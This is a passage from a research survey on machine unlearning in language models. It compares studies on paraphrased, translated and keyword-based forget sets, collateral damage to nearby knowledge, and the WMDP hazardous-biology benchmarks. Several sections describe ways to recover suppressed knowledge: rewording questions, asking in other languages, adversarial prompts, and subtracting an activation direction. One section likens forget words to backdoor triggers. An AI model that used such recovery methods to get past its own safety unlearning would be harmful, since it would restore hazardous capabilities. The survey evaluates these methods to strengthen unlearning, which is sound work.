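*Unlearning That Lasts* offers evidence on the other side, along with a stricter way to score forgetting. Its researchers wrote 100 forget questions about five historical events, such as the Challenger disaster and the Cod Wars. The answers are names, dates and places that a model is unlikely to guess. They used language models to write 15 paraphrases of each question. They asked each version alone and again after three questions and answers on retained subjects, which encourage the model to respond. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model gets every version wrong:

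$$\text{worst-case score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le m} I_{ij}.$$

$I_{ij}$ is 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly in version *j* and 0 otherwise, N is the number of questions, and *m* is the number of versions. A lower score means more complete forgetting, and adding versions can raise it but not lower it.

After a short run of RMU on the original wording, the worst-case score was 43 points higher than the score on the original questions alone. A test with only the original questions would have missed a lot of surviving knowledge. However, the Llama 3.2 model already had a gap of 31 points before any unlearning, because it gave many facts under some wordings but not others. An auditor should therefore compare the gaps before and after unlearning.

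The worst-case score also doesn't show why knowledge survived. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering any version of a question correctly, independently of the others. Over 15 versions, it will answer at least one correctly with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. A model that fails on every wording except one could get the same score by reliably answering 54% of the questions in that wording. Breaking the results down by type of wording would distinguish these cases. Successes scattered across types would suggest weak suppression, while successes concentrated in one type would suggest that the removed concept didn't cover that type.

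The researchers tested whether training on paraphrases helps by comparing two runs with the same amount of training. One made 60 passes through the original questions, and the other made 10 passes through the originals plus five paraphrases of each. Different models wrote the test paraphrases. The table gives worst-case scores, which started at 76%. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and JensUn is the paper's own method, which trains the model to answer "No idea" to the forget questions.

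| Method | Original wording only | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 2% |
| NPO | 3% | 6% |
| RMU | 19% | 12% |
| SimNPO | 29% | 32% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% |

Only RMU seems to have forgotten more with paraphrases, and the learning rate may account for the whole difference. In a separate search over learning rates with the original wording only, RMU also reached 12% at a higher learning rate. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 49.6 both in that run and in the run with paraphrases, compared with 56.6 in the run that left 19%.

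The zeros for gradient ascent are uninformative, because the model could no longer answer anything. NPO made the model forget slightly more without paraphrases, but accuracy on retained questions was 14%, compared with 45% with paraphrases. This agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding that paraphrases protect other knowledge, although here the researchers paraphrased the retain set as well, which may explain the higher accuracy.

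RMU's results also suggest that much of the surviving knowledge was weakly suppressed. After the short run of five passes through the original questions, its worst-case score must have been at least 43%, the size of the gap. After 60 passes through the same questions, it was 19%. The runs may have differed in other settings, but longer training on a single wording seems to have suppressed the knowledge under many of the other wordings too.

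Even a perfect worst-case score would not prove that the knowledge is gone. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small text encoder compares each incoming question with the topics to be forgotten. If they are close enough, the system redirects the model's activations away from that content. The encoder groups texts by topic regardless of wording, so it captures roughly the right concept and should still recognize a reworded question. But all of the knowledge is still in the model, as Turani and colleagues say themselves.

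### The wording the model first learned from

The effect of paraphrasing may depend on how the model learned the facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, varied this by fine-tuning models on facts about invented people. One group of models learned each fact from a single description, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", while the other learned it from three paraphrases.

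They then unlearned some of the facts with one of three forget sets:

- *Exact*: the texts from which the model had learned the fact.
- *Single*: one new description of it.
- *Multiple*: several new descriptions.

The unlearning methods were gradient ascent and *task vectors*. The latter trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original model. The researchers tested all the models on wordings that had appeared in neither stage.

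As unlearning gets stronger, a model loses both the target facts and the facts it should keep. Wu and colleagues divide the model's score on each set of facts by its starting value and plot one against the other. The area under the curve is 0.5 if the model loses both sets at the same rate, and approaches 1 if it loses the target facts while keeping the others.

Models that had learned from several paraphrases did as well as or better than the others in 44 of 48 comparisons. For example, when Gemma 2 unlearned the exact texts by gradient ascent, the area was 0.52 after learning from one description and 0.60 after learning from three. The comparisons are not independent, because they come from 24 experiments scored in two ways, but they cover three models and two datasets.

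A likely reason is that varied descriptions teach the model the fact more than a particular wording. Llama 2 gave the right answer in an unseen wording an average probability of 0.47 after learning from one description and 0.68 after three. If several wordings depend on the same stored fact, an update aimed at one should also affect the others. Wu and colleagues measured the outcome but not this mechanism.

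In 12 of their 16 comparisons, the area was larger when the forget set paraphrased the texts in multiple new descriptions than when it used the exact texts. This was true in 7 of 8 comparisons for models that had learned from one description, with an average gain of about 0.05, and in 5 of 8 for models that had learned from several, with an average gain of about 0.03. The difference is small, but it suggests that varied forget examples matter more when the model originally learned from a single description.

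Real documents usually mix facts to remove with facts to keep. Wu and colleagues trained models on short biographies and then tried to make them forget individual facts. The area was mostly close to 0.5, so the models lost both kinds of fact at about the same rate. Writing each fact as a separate sentence within the biography raised the area by 0.09 to 0.14. Removing everything about some of the people also helped, because the facts to forget then made up whole biographies.

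### Why paraphrasing helped in one study and not the other

Several differences could explain why Yoon and colleagues found a large benefit from paraphrasing the forget set and *Unlearning That Lasts* found almost none.

The most important difference may be that TOFU's name questions share a form, while the questions about historical events do not. One of these is about how many seconds after launch the Challenger broke apart, and another is about who was the first person executed in the Salem witch trials. The model has no shared form to unlearn here, so the historical forget set already has some of the variety that paraphrasing would add.

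The two models also learned the facts differently. The TOFU model learned about its invented authors by fine-tuning on fixed question-and-answer pairs, whereas Llama 3.2 was presumably trained on many documents about the Challenger disaster. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that paraphrased forget examples would then add less.

The amount of unlearning also differed. Yoon and colleagues' longest runs made about eight passes through their forget set (50 steps), compared with 60 passes through the historical questions. Longer unlearning may suppress the names after it has suppressed the frame, although plain gradient ascent would probably ruin the model first. Finally, Yoon and colleagues saw the benefit most clearly after further training or when they supplied the frame, while the comparison in *Unlearning That Lasts* used ordinary questions with no further training.

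No one has varied these factors together, so their relative importance is unknown. The results are compatible with a simple rule that curators should paraphrase the forget examples when many unrelated questions share their form. Paraphrasing will help less if the examples are already varied.

### Forgetting in another language

Translating a question changes nearly every word but keeps its meaning. An English forget set could specify either "these facts" or "these facts in English", and only a test in another language can distinguish the two concepts.

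Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, translated TOFU into four languages and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. They used TOFU's statistical test, which compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the forgotten authors. The unlearned model passes if the p-value is above 0.1, meaning that the test found no clear difference between the two. The table shows p-values for Llama 3 after unlearning a tenth of the authors.

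| Language of the test | Before unlearning | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.257 (pass) | 0.002 |
| Spanish | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.197 (pass) | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.249 (pass) | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi, native script | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.040 | 0.154 (pass) |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.174 (pass) | 0.090 |

After unlearning in English, the model failed only in native-script Hindi. Much of the forgetting still carried over there, since the p-value rose from almost zero to 0.04. A p-value doesn't measure how many facts remain, and a pass at 0.174 may differ little from a failure at 0.04. Forgetting carried over far less from Hindi to the European languages. Another model, Aya 23, failed in both native scripts after unlearning in English but passed in both romanised versions.

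Poor translation doesn't seem to explain the failure, because the model passed in romanised Hindi even though bilingual reviewers approved slightly fewer of the romanised examples they checked (94.25%) than of the native-script ones (96.5%).

More unlearning in English might not fix the incomplete forgetting in Hindi. Unlearning in English lowered Llama 3's general score on TOFU from 0.62 to 0.60 in English, but from 0.41 to 0.28 in native-script Hindi, where the model still kept too much of the target. Stronger suppression could make the model pass the forgetting test in Hindi but lower its general score there even further.

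Lizzo and Heck also looked inside the model for the source of the difference. Their unlearning method finds the directions in the model's weights that a task depends on and subtracts them. They separated these directions into a part shared by all the languages and a part specific to each. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in every language, while removing a language-specific part mainly affected that language. Whether an edit removes "these facts" or only "these facts in English" may therefore depend on which part it changes. They tested transfer only with this method. Six others, including gradient ascent and NPO, fell short of the pass mark even in English.

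Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, also varied the language of the original learning. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, fine-tuned a separate Qwen2.5 model on each version, and unlearned two of the 200 authors in each language in turn. Their main method trained the model to prefer an "I don't know" answer to the true one. A language model then judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

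The table gives the change in points on questions about the forgotten authors, asked in the language in which the model had learned about them. Each figure is an average over five choices of authors.

| Learned in (score before) | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (93) | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese (82) | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
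| German (90) | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian (95) | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish (99) | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Forgetting was nearly complete when the languages matched and usually slight when they did not. Xiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting transfers best between languages that share a script and a family, and from languages that are common in the model's original training data. English fits the second pattern well. But unlearning in English affected the Turkish facts at least as much as the German ones, even though German is more closely related to English, so similarity between languages can't fully explain the transfer.

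In languages other than the one used for fine-tuning, the models started at only 4 to 16 points. A 5-point fall could therefore mean that a model lost a third or more of its knowledge, and the margins of error are often nearly as large as the changes. The comparisons in the table start from scores high enough to be informative.

The model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when asked in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. The model could apparently access the facts from English questions but had trouble putting the answers into English. In another experiment that supports this explanation, Xiang and colleagues asked the English-trained model questions in German but told it to reply in English, and its score rose by 61 points. Across pairs of languages, larger gains of this kind were correlated (0.50) with stronger transfer of forgetting.

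They also found that unlearning mainly changed the model's activations in the later layers, which turn its internal representation into words, and left the relations between languages in the earlier layers largely intact. This suggested that the model might still contain the facts. To check, they unlearned a different group of authors in a copy of the model and recorded the average change in its activations. They then subtracted this change from the first unlearned model's activations as it answered questions.

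Subtracting this direction recovered about half of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma 2. The direction came from English questions about other authors, so it contained none of the forgotten facts, yet subtracting it also restored some answers in the other languages. Random directions of the same size had a much weaker effect. The researchers tuned the strength of the subtraction on the forgotten questions themselves, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to what an outsider would typically recover.

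A general signal against answering, which someone can subtract without knowing the facts, is good evidence of weak suppression, but the examples could also have specified the wrong concept. The model that learned the facts in German and unlearned them in English still scored about 49 in German without any intervention, so for many German questions the signal was either absent or too faint to matter.

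## Experiments on keywords and nearby knowledge

After unlearning, a model can often still produce the targeted knowledge when prompted in different words or another language. Unlearning can also remove knowledge unintentionally, and much of this damage seems to depend on which words appear in the forget set. One sign of this is that unlearning methods need only a small part of the forget set.

### Unlearning with a twentieth of the examples

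In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to unlearn hazardous biology using small random samples of the WMDP forget set. They measured *unlearning effectiveness*, which is 100% minus the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. Each question has four choices, so a model that guesses at random has an unlearning effectiveness of 75% on average.

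| Share of forget set used | RMU: effectiveness | RMU: MMLU | NPO: effectiveness | NPO: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 58.5% | 35.4% | 58.5% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 72.0% | 56.7% | 72.5% | 54.1% |
| 10%, chosen at random | 72.4% | 56.7% | 74.5% | 50.7% |
| All | 69.5% | 57.5% | 74.1% | 52.2% |

Pal and colleagues call this the coreset effect, because a *coreset* is a small part of a dataset that gives about the same result as the whole. They also found it on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and on the books and news articles in MUSE. Three methods of choosing the sample that were more elaborate than random choice, such as taking the passages that the model had memorised best, brought little or no improvement.

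The small sample's 2.5-point lead with RMU doesn't show that fewer examples work better. Scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across random samples, and the number of passes differed too. RMU normally makes one pass through the full forget set, but the effect appeared only with more passes, and with 1% of the examples it took more than 70. Seventy passes through 1% of the set involve about as much training as 0.7 passes through all of it, so the small sample provided a similar amount of training with far less variety.

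To find out what the small samples had in common with the full set, Pal and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to pick the words most relevant to biosecurity. They deleted all the other words and trained on the remaining strings for 300 passes. This produced most of the effect, though less than the complete passages did. Strings of keywords contain no statements, so the model is very unlikely to have learned from them which statements were dangerous.

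Many of the complete passages aren't dangerous either. One says that *E. coli* is the most common pathogen in urine cultures, that other bacteria are becoming more frequent, and that some strains resist penicillin. A doctor treating a bladder infection needs to know this. Another lists the diseases for which researchers have tested vaccines based on adenoviruses. The unlearned models produced gibberish when Pal and colleagues gave them these passages to continue. The model trained only on keywords continued the vaccine passage mainly with the words "were" and "and". The forget set includes these passages, so the models failed on them because the instructions were wrong.

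### Redundant examples or an undemanding test

Pal and colleagues suspect that the forget examples are redundant. If the passages closely resemble one another, a small sample contains nearly all the information in the full set, and unlearning with either should remove the same knowledge. Two results fit this explanation. When they averaged the parameters of a small-sample model and a full-set model in different proportions, every mixture had about the same unlearning effectiveness. Adversarial prompts also recovered similar amounts of knowledge from the two models, lowering effectiveness by 20.7 points for the 5% sample and 21.8 points for the full set.

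They also predict that the effect would be much weaker if the examples were independent of one another. But independence alone might not weaken it that much, because a random sample of independent passages about one narrow subject would still contain most of that subject's vocabulary.

The effect could also arise because the test can't distinguish between different concepts the model might have forgotten. A method does well on the test if the model fails the WMDP questions and keeps its average score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. A model that forgot hazardous biology would meet both conditions, but so would one that forgot anything that uses the technical terms of microbiology. The averaging experiment can't rule out this explanation, because it was scored the same way.

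One result does suggest a difference between the models. When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, the small-sample models regained more of the biology knowledge than the full-set model, and did so faster.

Both explanations can be true. If the forget passages share a vocabulary, a few of them are enough to suppress it, and if the WMDP questions use the same vocabulary, suppressing it will look like success on the test. The keyword experiment supports the second explanation more strongly, since redundancy among passages wouldn't explain why their sentences hardly matter. A direct check would use examples that separate the keywords from the harmful knowledge, such as harmless questions that contain the keywords.

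### A virus among the wrong answers

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) had already run such a check in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, which appears often in WMDP's forget data. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct.

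The altered questions still included the right answer, and an absurd alternative should make a question easier. The original model, Zephyr-7B, generally scored higher on them. After RMU, however, the swap cut accuracy across MMLU by about 28 points, to near chance. A version of RMU with extra adversarial training did worse than chance in every reported category.

The retain set could not have prevented this. RMU's retain examples came from WikiText, a 2016 collection of Wikipedia articles, and the virus got its name in 2020, so none of the examples could contain the name.

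Thaker and colleagues found another shortcut in Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO). ECO leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate classifier to recognise questions about the forget target. When the classifier recognises one, ECO corrupts the numerical form of the question before the model processes it. For WMDP, ECO's developers trained the classifier on the benchmark's questions rather than its forget documents.

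The testing software begins every question with a sentence naming its topic. Many of the retained topics had "college" in their names, such as "college biology", but none of the WMDP topics did. The classifier separated the two groups perfectly by relying on that word. Without the opening sentence, its accuracy was 37%, which is worse than guessing between two groups.

Thaker and colleagues also built a deliberately crude filter for TOFU. It searches each question and answer for the full name of a forgotten author and refuses if it finds one. It refused at least 99.7% of the forget questions and none of the retain questions. TOFU's question-and-answer pairs nearly always include the full name. But in an ordinary conversation, someone might ask "What else did she write?", and the filter could miss the exchange.

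### Forget words as accidental triggers

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* compares the effect of "SARS-CoV-2" to a *backdoor attack*. In such an attack, someone adds training examples that pair a trigger, such as a rare word, with a chosen behaviour. The model then behaves normally until the trigger appears. The researchers argue that unlearning creates triggers by accident, which is easiest to see in RMU's loss:

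$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\lVert z_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\lVert z_\theta(x)-z_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $z_\theta(x)$ is the activations at one layer for the tokens of text x, and $z_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's activations. The random vector u has length 1, c sets how far the activations must move, and the α's are weights. The forget term is smallest when every token in a forget passage has activations *cu*. A model can reduce this term by shifting its activations toward *cu* whenever "SARS-CoV-2" appears, whatever the text is about. The retain term penalises that shift only if the name also appears in a retain passage.

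The paper models the effect of a forget word in a harmless question as random noise in the activations, with variance η. To a first approximation, the model's output then changes by a random amount with covariance

$$\eta\,J^{\top}J,$$

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activations. More noise in the activations means more erratic answers, so a larger c should make the model more fragile. When the researchers increased c, accuracy on the altered MMLU questions did tend to fall.

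Their repair, *random noise augmentation*, adds a small random vector δ with variance ν to $z_{\text{ref}}(x)$ in the retain term during unlearning. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to the kind of shift that a forget word causes. The method doesn't need a list of words that might become triggers. Adding ordinary news reports about the pandemic to the retain set instead would protect only against words the curator had thought of.

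The researchers tested the repair with the same "SARS-CoV-2" swap. Without the noise, accuracy on the altered questions was 19% lower than the original model's for RMU and between 28% and 58% lower for six methods based on preference optimisation, including versions of NPO. Adding noise recovered 34% of the loss for RMU, more than 80% for two RMU variants, and between 18.5% and 91% for the preference-based methods. Scores on the unaltered MMLU and WMDP questions stayed about the same. Too much noise lowered accuracy on the altered questions again.

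The paper's mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. It gives the probability that a forget word does not increase the repaired model's loss as approximately

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1+\frac{\lVert g_{\text{alt}}\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)^{-1}\right],$$

where g and $g_{\text{alt}}$ are the gradients of the loss for the original and the altered question. The arctangent is positive, so the probability is always below one half. If the two noise levels are equal and the gradients have the same length, it is about 0.35. A small increase in loss need not change the model's answer, so the repair can still work in practice, but the case for it rests on the experiments.

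*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for questions that mix forget and retain material, reports a similar test with different results for some methods. The inserted terms were drawn at random from a list of frequent expressions in the forget documents. One altered question, about the degree of a field extension in abstract algebra, offered "Mpro", a viral enzyme, as an answer. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, a relative loss of 19%. Accuracy with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than two percentage points and usually rose.

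Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make the forget terms so improbable that the model rejects them more easily as answers. That doesn't explain the large losses in the random-noise experiments, where preference-based methods did worse than RMU. Those experiments always inserted the same very frequent term and used models that were trained differently. Three papers found that forget words disrupt RMU, but the evidence on NPO and its relatives is inconsistent.

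### Two questions in one prompt

An unlearned model also has to handle prompts that ask about both what it should forget and what it should keep. Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. In one prompt, they asked for the name of an author born in Astana in 1952 and then for the name of an author born in Accra in 1953. A model retrained without the Astana author did not name him correctly but still named the Accra author, Adwoa Ampomah.

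The unlearned models tended to treat both questions in a pair alike. One that had learned to prefer refusals refused both, while ECO gave both names. Gradient ascent was more stable, scoring about the same on retained questions whether it got them alone or in pairs, but its answers were already worse when it got them alone.

BLUR extended this test to other benchmarks. For Harry Potter and the celebrities in RWKU, the unlearned models' answers to retained questions overlapped with the original model's answers only a third to a half as much when a forget question came first. For the model unlearned with gradient ascent on Harry Potter, for example, the overlap score fell from 0.31 to 0.14. BLUR doesn't report how much the original model's answers change when it gets two questions at once, so some of the fall may come from the longer prompt.

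Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, included the missing comparison by also pairing retained questions with each other. Their separability score is

$$\mathrm{SEPS}=\max(\mathrm{RIS}-\mathrm{FIS},\,0).$$

RIS is the average quality of the answers to retained questions in mixed prompts, and FIS is the same average for forget questions. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that treats both kinds of question alike scores 0.

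The experiments covered ten methods on TOFU. When the task was to forget two authors, the five methods designed only to avoid the right answer scored between 0.02 and 0.04. One of these had done very well on single questions, scoring 0.97 for forgetting and 0.72 for keeping other knowledge. When the prompt also contained a forget question, models trained with these methods answered the retained question about as badly as they answered a forget question on its own.

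The five methods that train the model to say "I don't know" reached at most 0.28. When a prompt contained two retained questions, the models often answered the second one badly. When it contained two forget questions, they often answered the first one better than they would have answered it alone. Every training prompt had contained exactly one question, and the models had apparently learned when to refuse partly from that format.

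Jeung and colleagues propose unlearning with prompts that mix forget and retain questions, so that a prompt is no longer tied to a single label. Models trained this way could tell the two kinds apart in prompts with up to eight questions. Like the paraphrases that Yoon and colleagues used, this remedy relies on the choice of examples.

Some questions can't be split into a part to forget and a part to keep. Hu and colleagues asked models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books to compare them with *The Lord of the Rings*. In more than 80% of cases, a language model judge scored the answers below 3 out of 5 for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. When asked how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power, the model unlearned with gradient ascent repeated the question.

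A low score is clearly a failure when the answer is gibberish, but Hu and colleagues admit that they are unsure what the right answer is. A model could describe the Ring and say that it doesn't know the Wand. It could also use the question's hint that the Wand has something to do with power.

### The losses behind an average

Researchers usually check for over-removal with an average over many subjects, which can hide large losses in individual subjects, as it does for RMU. Thaker and colleagues reproduce the following accuracies from Li and colleagues' original WMDP experiments.

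| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% |

The overall MMLU score fell by one point, while the virology score fell to chance level. MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and only 166 of them are about virology. The model's correct answers on these questions fell from 87 to 43, which lowers the overall score by 0.3 points if every question counts equally. A method could therefore destroy a model's knowledge of a subject this size without any visible change in the average.

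The pattern matches the gap in the WMDP lists, which had biology papers to forget but only Wikipedia text to keep. The model lost much less knowledge of college biology, which is further from the forget papers. Li and colleagues used virology to check what the model had kept, so they did not intend to remove all virology knowledge.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured such losses at many distances from the target. They extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions and found the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles for each. A language model then wrote multiple-choice questions about these articles, about 353,000 in all. For a target concept c, the *ripple effect* at distance x is

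$$R_c(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c':\,d(c,c')=x}\big[U(\theta,c')-U(\theta',c')\big],$$

where θ is the original model, θ′ is the unlearned one, and U is accuracy on questions about concept c′. The distance d comes from a numerical comparison of the articles' text. For influenza B, the nearest articles include influenza A, somewhat more distant ones cover rhinoviruses, and articles several hundred places down the list cover general topics such as herd immunity.

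They tested eight methods on Llama 3 8B. All of them reduced accuracy most near the target, and with nearly all of them it recovered farther away. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, accuracy rose smoothly with distance, while with GradDiff it stayed low at every distance. ELM's curves were nearly identical across four model families, and RMU's across two. How the damage spreads therefore seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

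The methods also removed too little knowledge near the target. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell much further than accuracy on questions about the most similar articles. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and suggest that the methods suppress particular phrasings. They also remark that a model may have unlearned only the items used in training. RMU trains on papers, not on the WMDP questions, so that explanation can't be right for RMU.

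The gap may partly reflect how common the knowledge is. Experts wrote the WMDP questions, while the new questions test facts from Wikipedia, which a model has probably seen in many places. The gap is also smaller if the researchers measure distance by similarity instead of by rank in the list of articles. A fairer comparison would use expert and encyclopedic questions about the same topic.

Multiple-choice tests can miss another kind of damage, since a model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a sensible answer. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) therefore used open questions in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They define a *knowledge hole* as a valid question that the original model answers well, but the unlearned model answers badly, and that can't be answered from the forget set.

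The researchers looked for unintended gaps in the model's knowledge in two ways. To test nearby knowledge, they took keywords from the forget examples and had a language model write harmless questions with them. If a forget example describes mixing two substances to make a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Up to 75.2% of the answers to these questions received the lowest score, 1 out of 10, which usually meant the answer was incomplete or meaningless.

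To find holes further away, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to write valid questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. Of these questions, 98.7% got the lowest score. But the researchers had kept only questions whose answers were already gibberish, so this figure shows that many such questions exist but doesn't measure how often a user would come across one. The 75.2% figure is more informative because the researchers wrote those questions without looking at the unlearned model's answers.

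Adding the holes to the retain set helped only partly. Some of the harmful knowledge came back, and new holes appeared elsewhere. One would expect this if each repair protects only the kinds of question somebody has already found.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that also process images, and varies phrasing instead of keywords. The model is asked for harmless text that follows general patterns from the forget answers, such as step-by-step instructions or the phrase "fill A with B". A model that refuses has lost the ability to write in that pattern, as well as its knowledge of the dangerous subject.

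### When the two sets overlap

These losses are largest where the knowledge to keep resembles the knowledge to forget. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, varied this resemblance deliberately in image classifiers. They measured how entangled a forget set S and a retain set R are in the original model's features:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\varphi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\lVert\varphi_j-\mu_S\rVert^2}{\frac12\big(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_S-\mu\rVert^2\big)} .$$

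Here $\varphi_i$ is the list of features for image $i$, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the average features of the two sets, and $\mu$ is the average over all the images. The score is high if each set is widely spread but their centres are close together, so that the two sets overlap in feature space.

For each dataset, they made three forget sets of 3,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the entanglement scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They then compared each unlearned model with a retrained one by its accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new images. Every algorithm matched the retrained model less closely on the highly entangled sets than on the less entangled ones. Methods that give the forgotten images wrong labels were affected most, probably because the model also learned to mislabel retained images with similar features.

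Zhao and colleagues studied data deletion, where the forget set is complete by definition. Overlap therefore makes unlearning harder even if the curator has made no mistake. They also found that most algorithms had more trouble unlearning examples the original model had memorised, so overlap isn't the only source of difficulty. They chose the forget sets by distance from the average image, which may have changed other things besides overlap, such as how typical the images were.

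This problem is worse in concept removal, because a curator can lower the measured overlap by choosing an easy retain set, such as general encyclopedia articles when the target is hazardous biology. A low score then reflects the choice of retain examples more than how easy the concept is to remove.

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) presents GraphSU, a method that uses overlap to decide what else to forget. It addresses the problem that other training examples can support a deleted fact. For example, a company may want a model to forget that it plans to buy a firm for $850 million, but a second document may mention that the company's largest investment of the year is worth about $850 million.

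GraphSU connects training examples in a graph. The strength of a connection depends on whether two examples share names, relations or values, on how similar their meanings are, and on whether they would push the model's activations in similar directions. The method then spreads a score outwards from the listed examples:

$$r=\rho\sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty}(1-\rho)^{\ell}(P^{\top})^{\ell}s .$$

The vector s marks the listed examples, P gives the share of the score that passes along each connection, and ρ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the score fades with the number of steps ℓ. GraphSU adds the highest-scoring neighbours to the forget set but gives them less weight than the listed examples.

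On TOFU, the small model GPT-2 Medium still revealed the target in 46.8% of probes after GraphSU, compared with 93.3% when the same procedure used only the listed examples. With Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 13.3% and 93.7%. GraphSU did much worse when it had to remove one detail from an answer and keep the rest, and GPT-2 Medium still revealed the target in 81.7% of probes.

The graph mainly addresses under-removal, and it takes its additional forget examples from the retain set. The requester may still want to keep an example that helps to reveal the target. In a variant of the TOFU experiment where a small local model extracted the facts for the graph, word overlap with the correct retained answers fell from 73% to 30%. The unlearned model also became worse at predicting neighbouring facts than retained facts in general. Khan and colleagues show that a curator can use connections between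 facts to identify which examples matter, but the requester still has to choose which of them to give up.

### Knowledge with two uses

For some targets, choosing better examples may not help, because the same knowledge is both harmful and useful. A doctor has to know how a pathogen spreads to contain an outbreak, and an attacker could use the same fact to start one. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is both a medicine and a possible biological weapon, so the question could belong in either the forget set or the retain set.

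This problem goes further than the one in the Potter example, where the intended concept existed but the lists did not uniquely specify it. If medical knowledge and weapons knowledge differ only in what somebody plans to do with them, no rule that sorts facts into "forget" and "keep" can separate them. A crossed example would have to contain the hazardous knowledge without the useful knowledge, which is impossible if they are the same.

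Reasoning adds a second difficulty. If two harmless facts A and B together imply a dangerous fact C, a model that has forgotten only C can work it out again. To prevent this, the unlearning method would have to remove A or B, weaken the model's reasoning in general, or block this one inference. Removing A or B loses useful knowledge, and weakening the model's reasoning does far more damage. For this reason, Rinberg and colleagues accept that some damage beyond the target concept is unavoidable. The difficulty grows as models get better at reasoning.

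However, much of the damage in these experiments is unrelated to dual use. Knowing the degree of a field extension doesn't help anyone build a weapon, yet RMU made a model more likely to fail such a question when one of the wrong answers named a viral enzyme. The second of two harmless questions about TOFU authors has no dual use either. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish unavoidable losses from incidental ones, which occur because two subjects appear together in the training data. Their curves suggest that incidental losses are common, since methods with the same target damaged distant subjects to very different degrees. But the methods also differed in how strongly they suppressed the target, so we can't tell from the curves how much of the damage was avoidable.

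Thaker and colleagues' results also suggest that RMU's loss of accuracy on virology was avoidable. They trained a simple classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and used it to block questions it classified as hazardous. Accuracy on WMDP biology fell to 31.7%, about as low as with RMU, but accuracy on MMLU virology was 49.4%, close to the original 52.4%. Something in the questions therefore distinguishes most of the hazardous ones from ordinary virology.

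That something might be the style of the two tests rather than the danger of their content, as with the word "college". The classifier also lowered overall MMLU accuracy to 54.1%. When Thaker and colleagues trained it on the documents in WMDP's forget set instead of the questions, it did no better than chance on the questions, so the documents hadn't taught it which questions they were supposed to cover.

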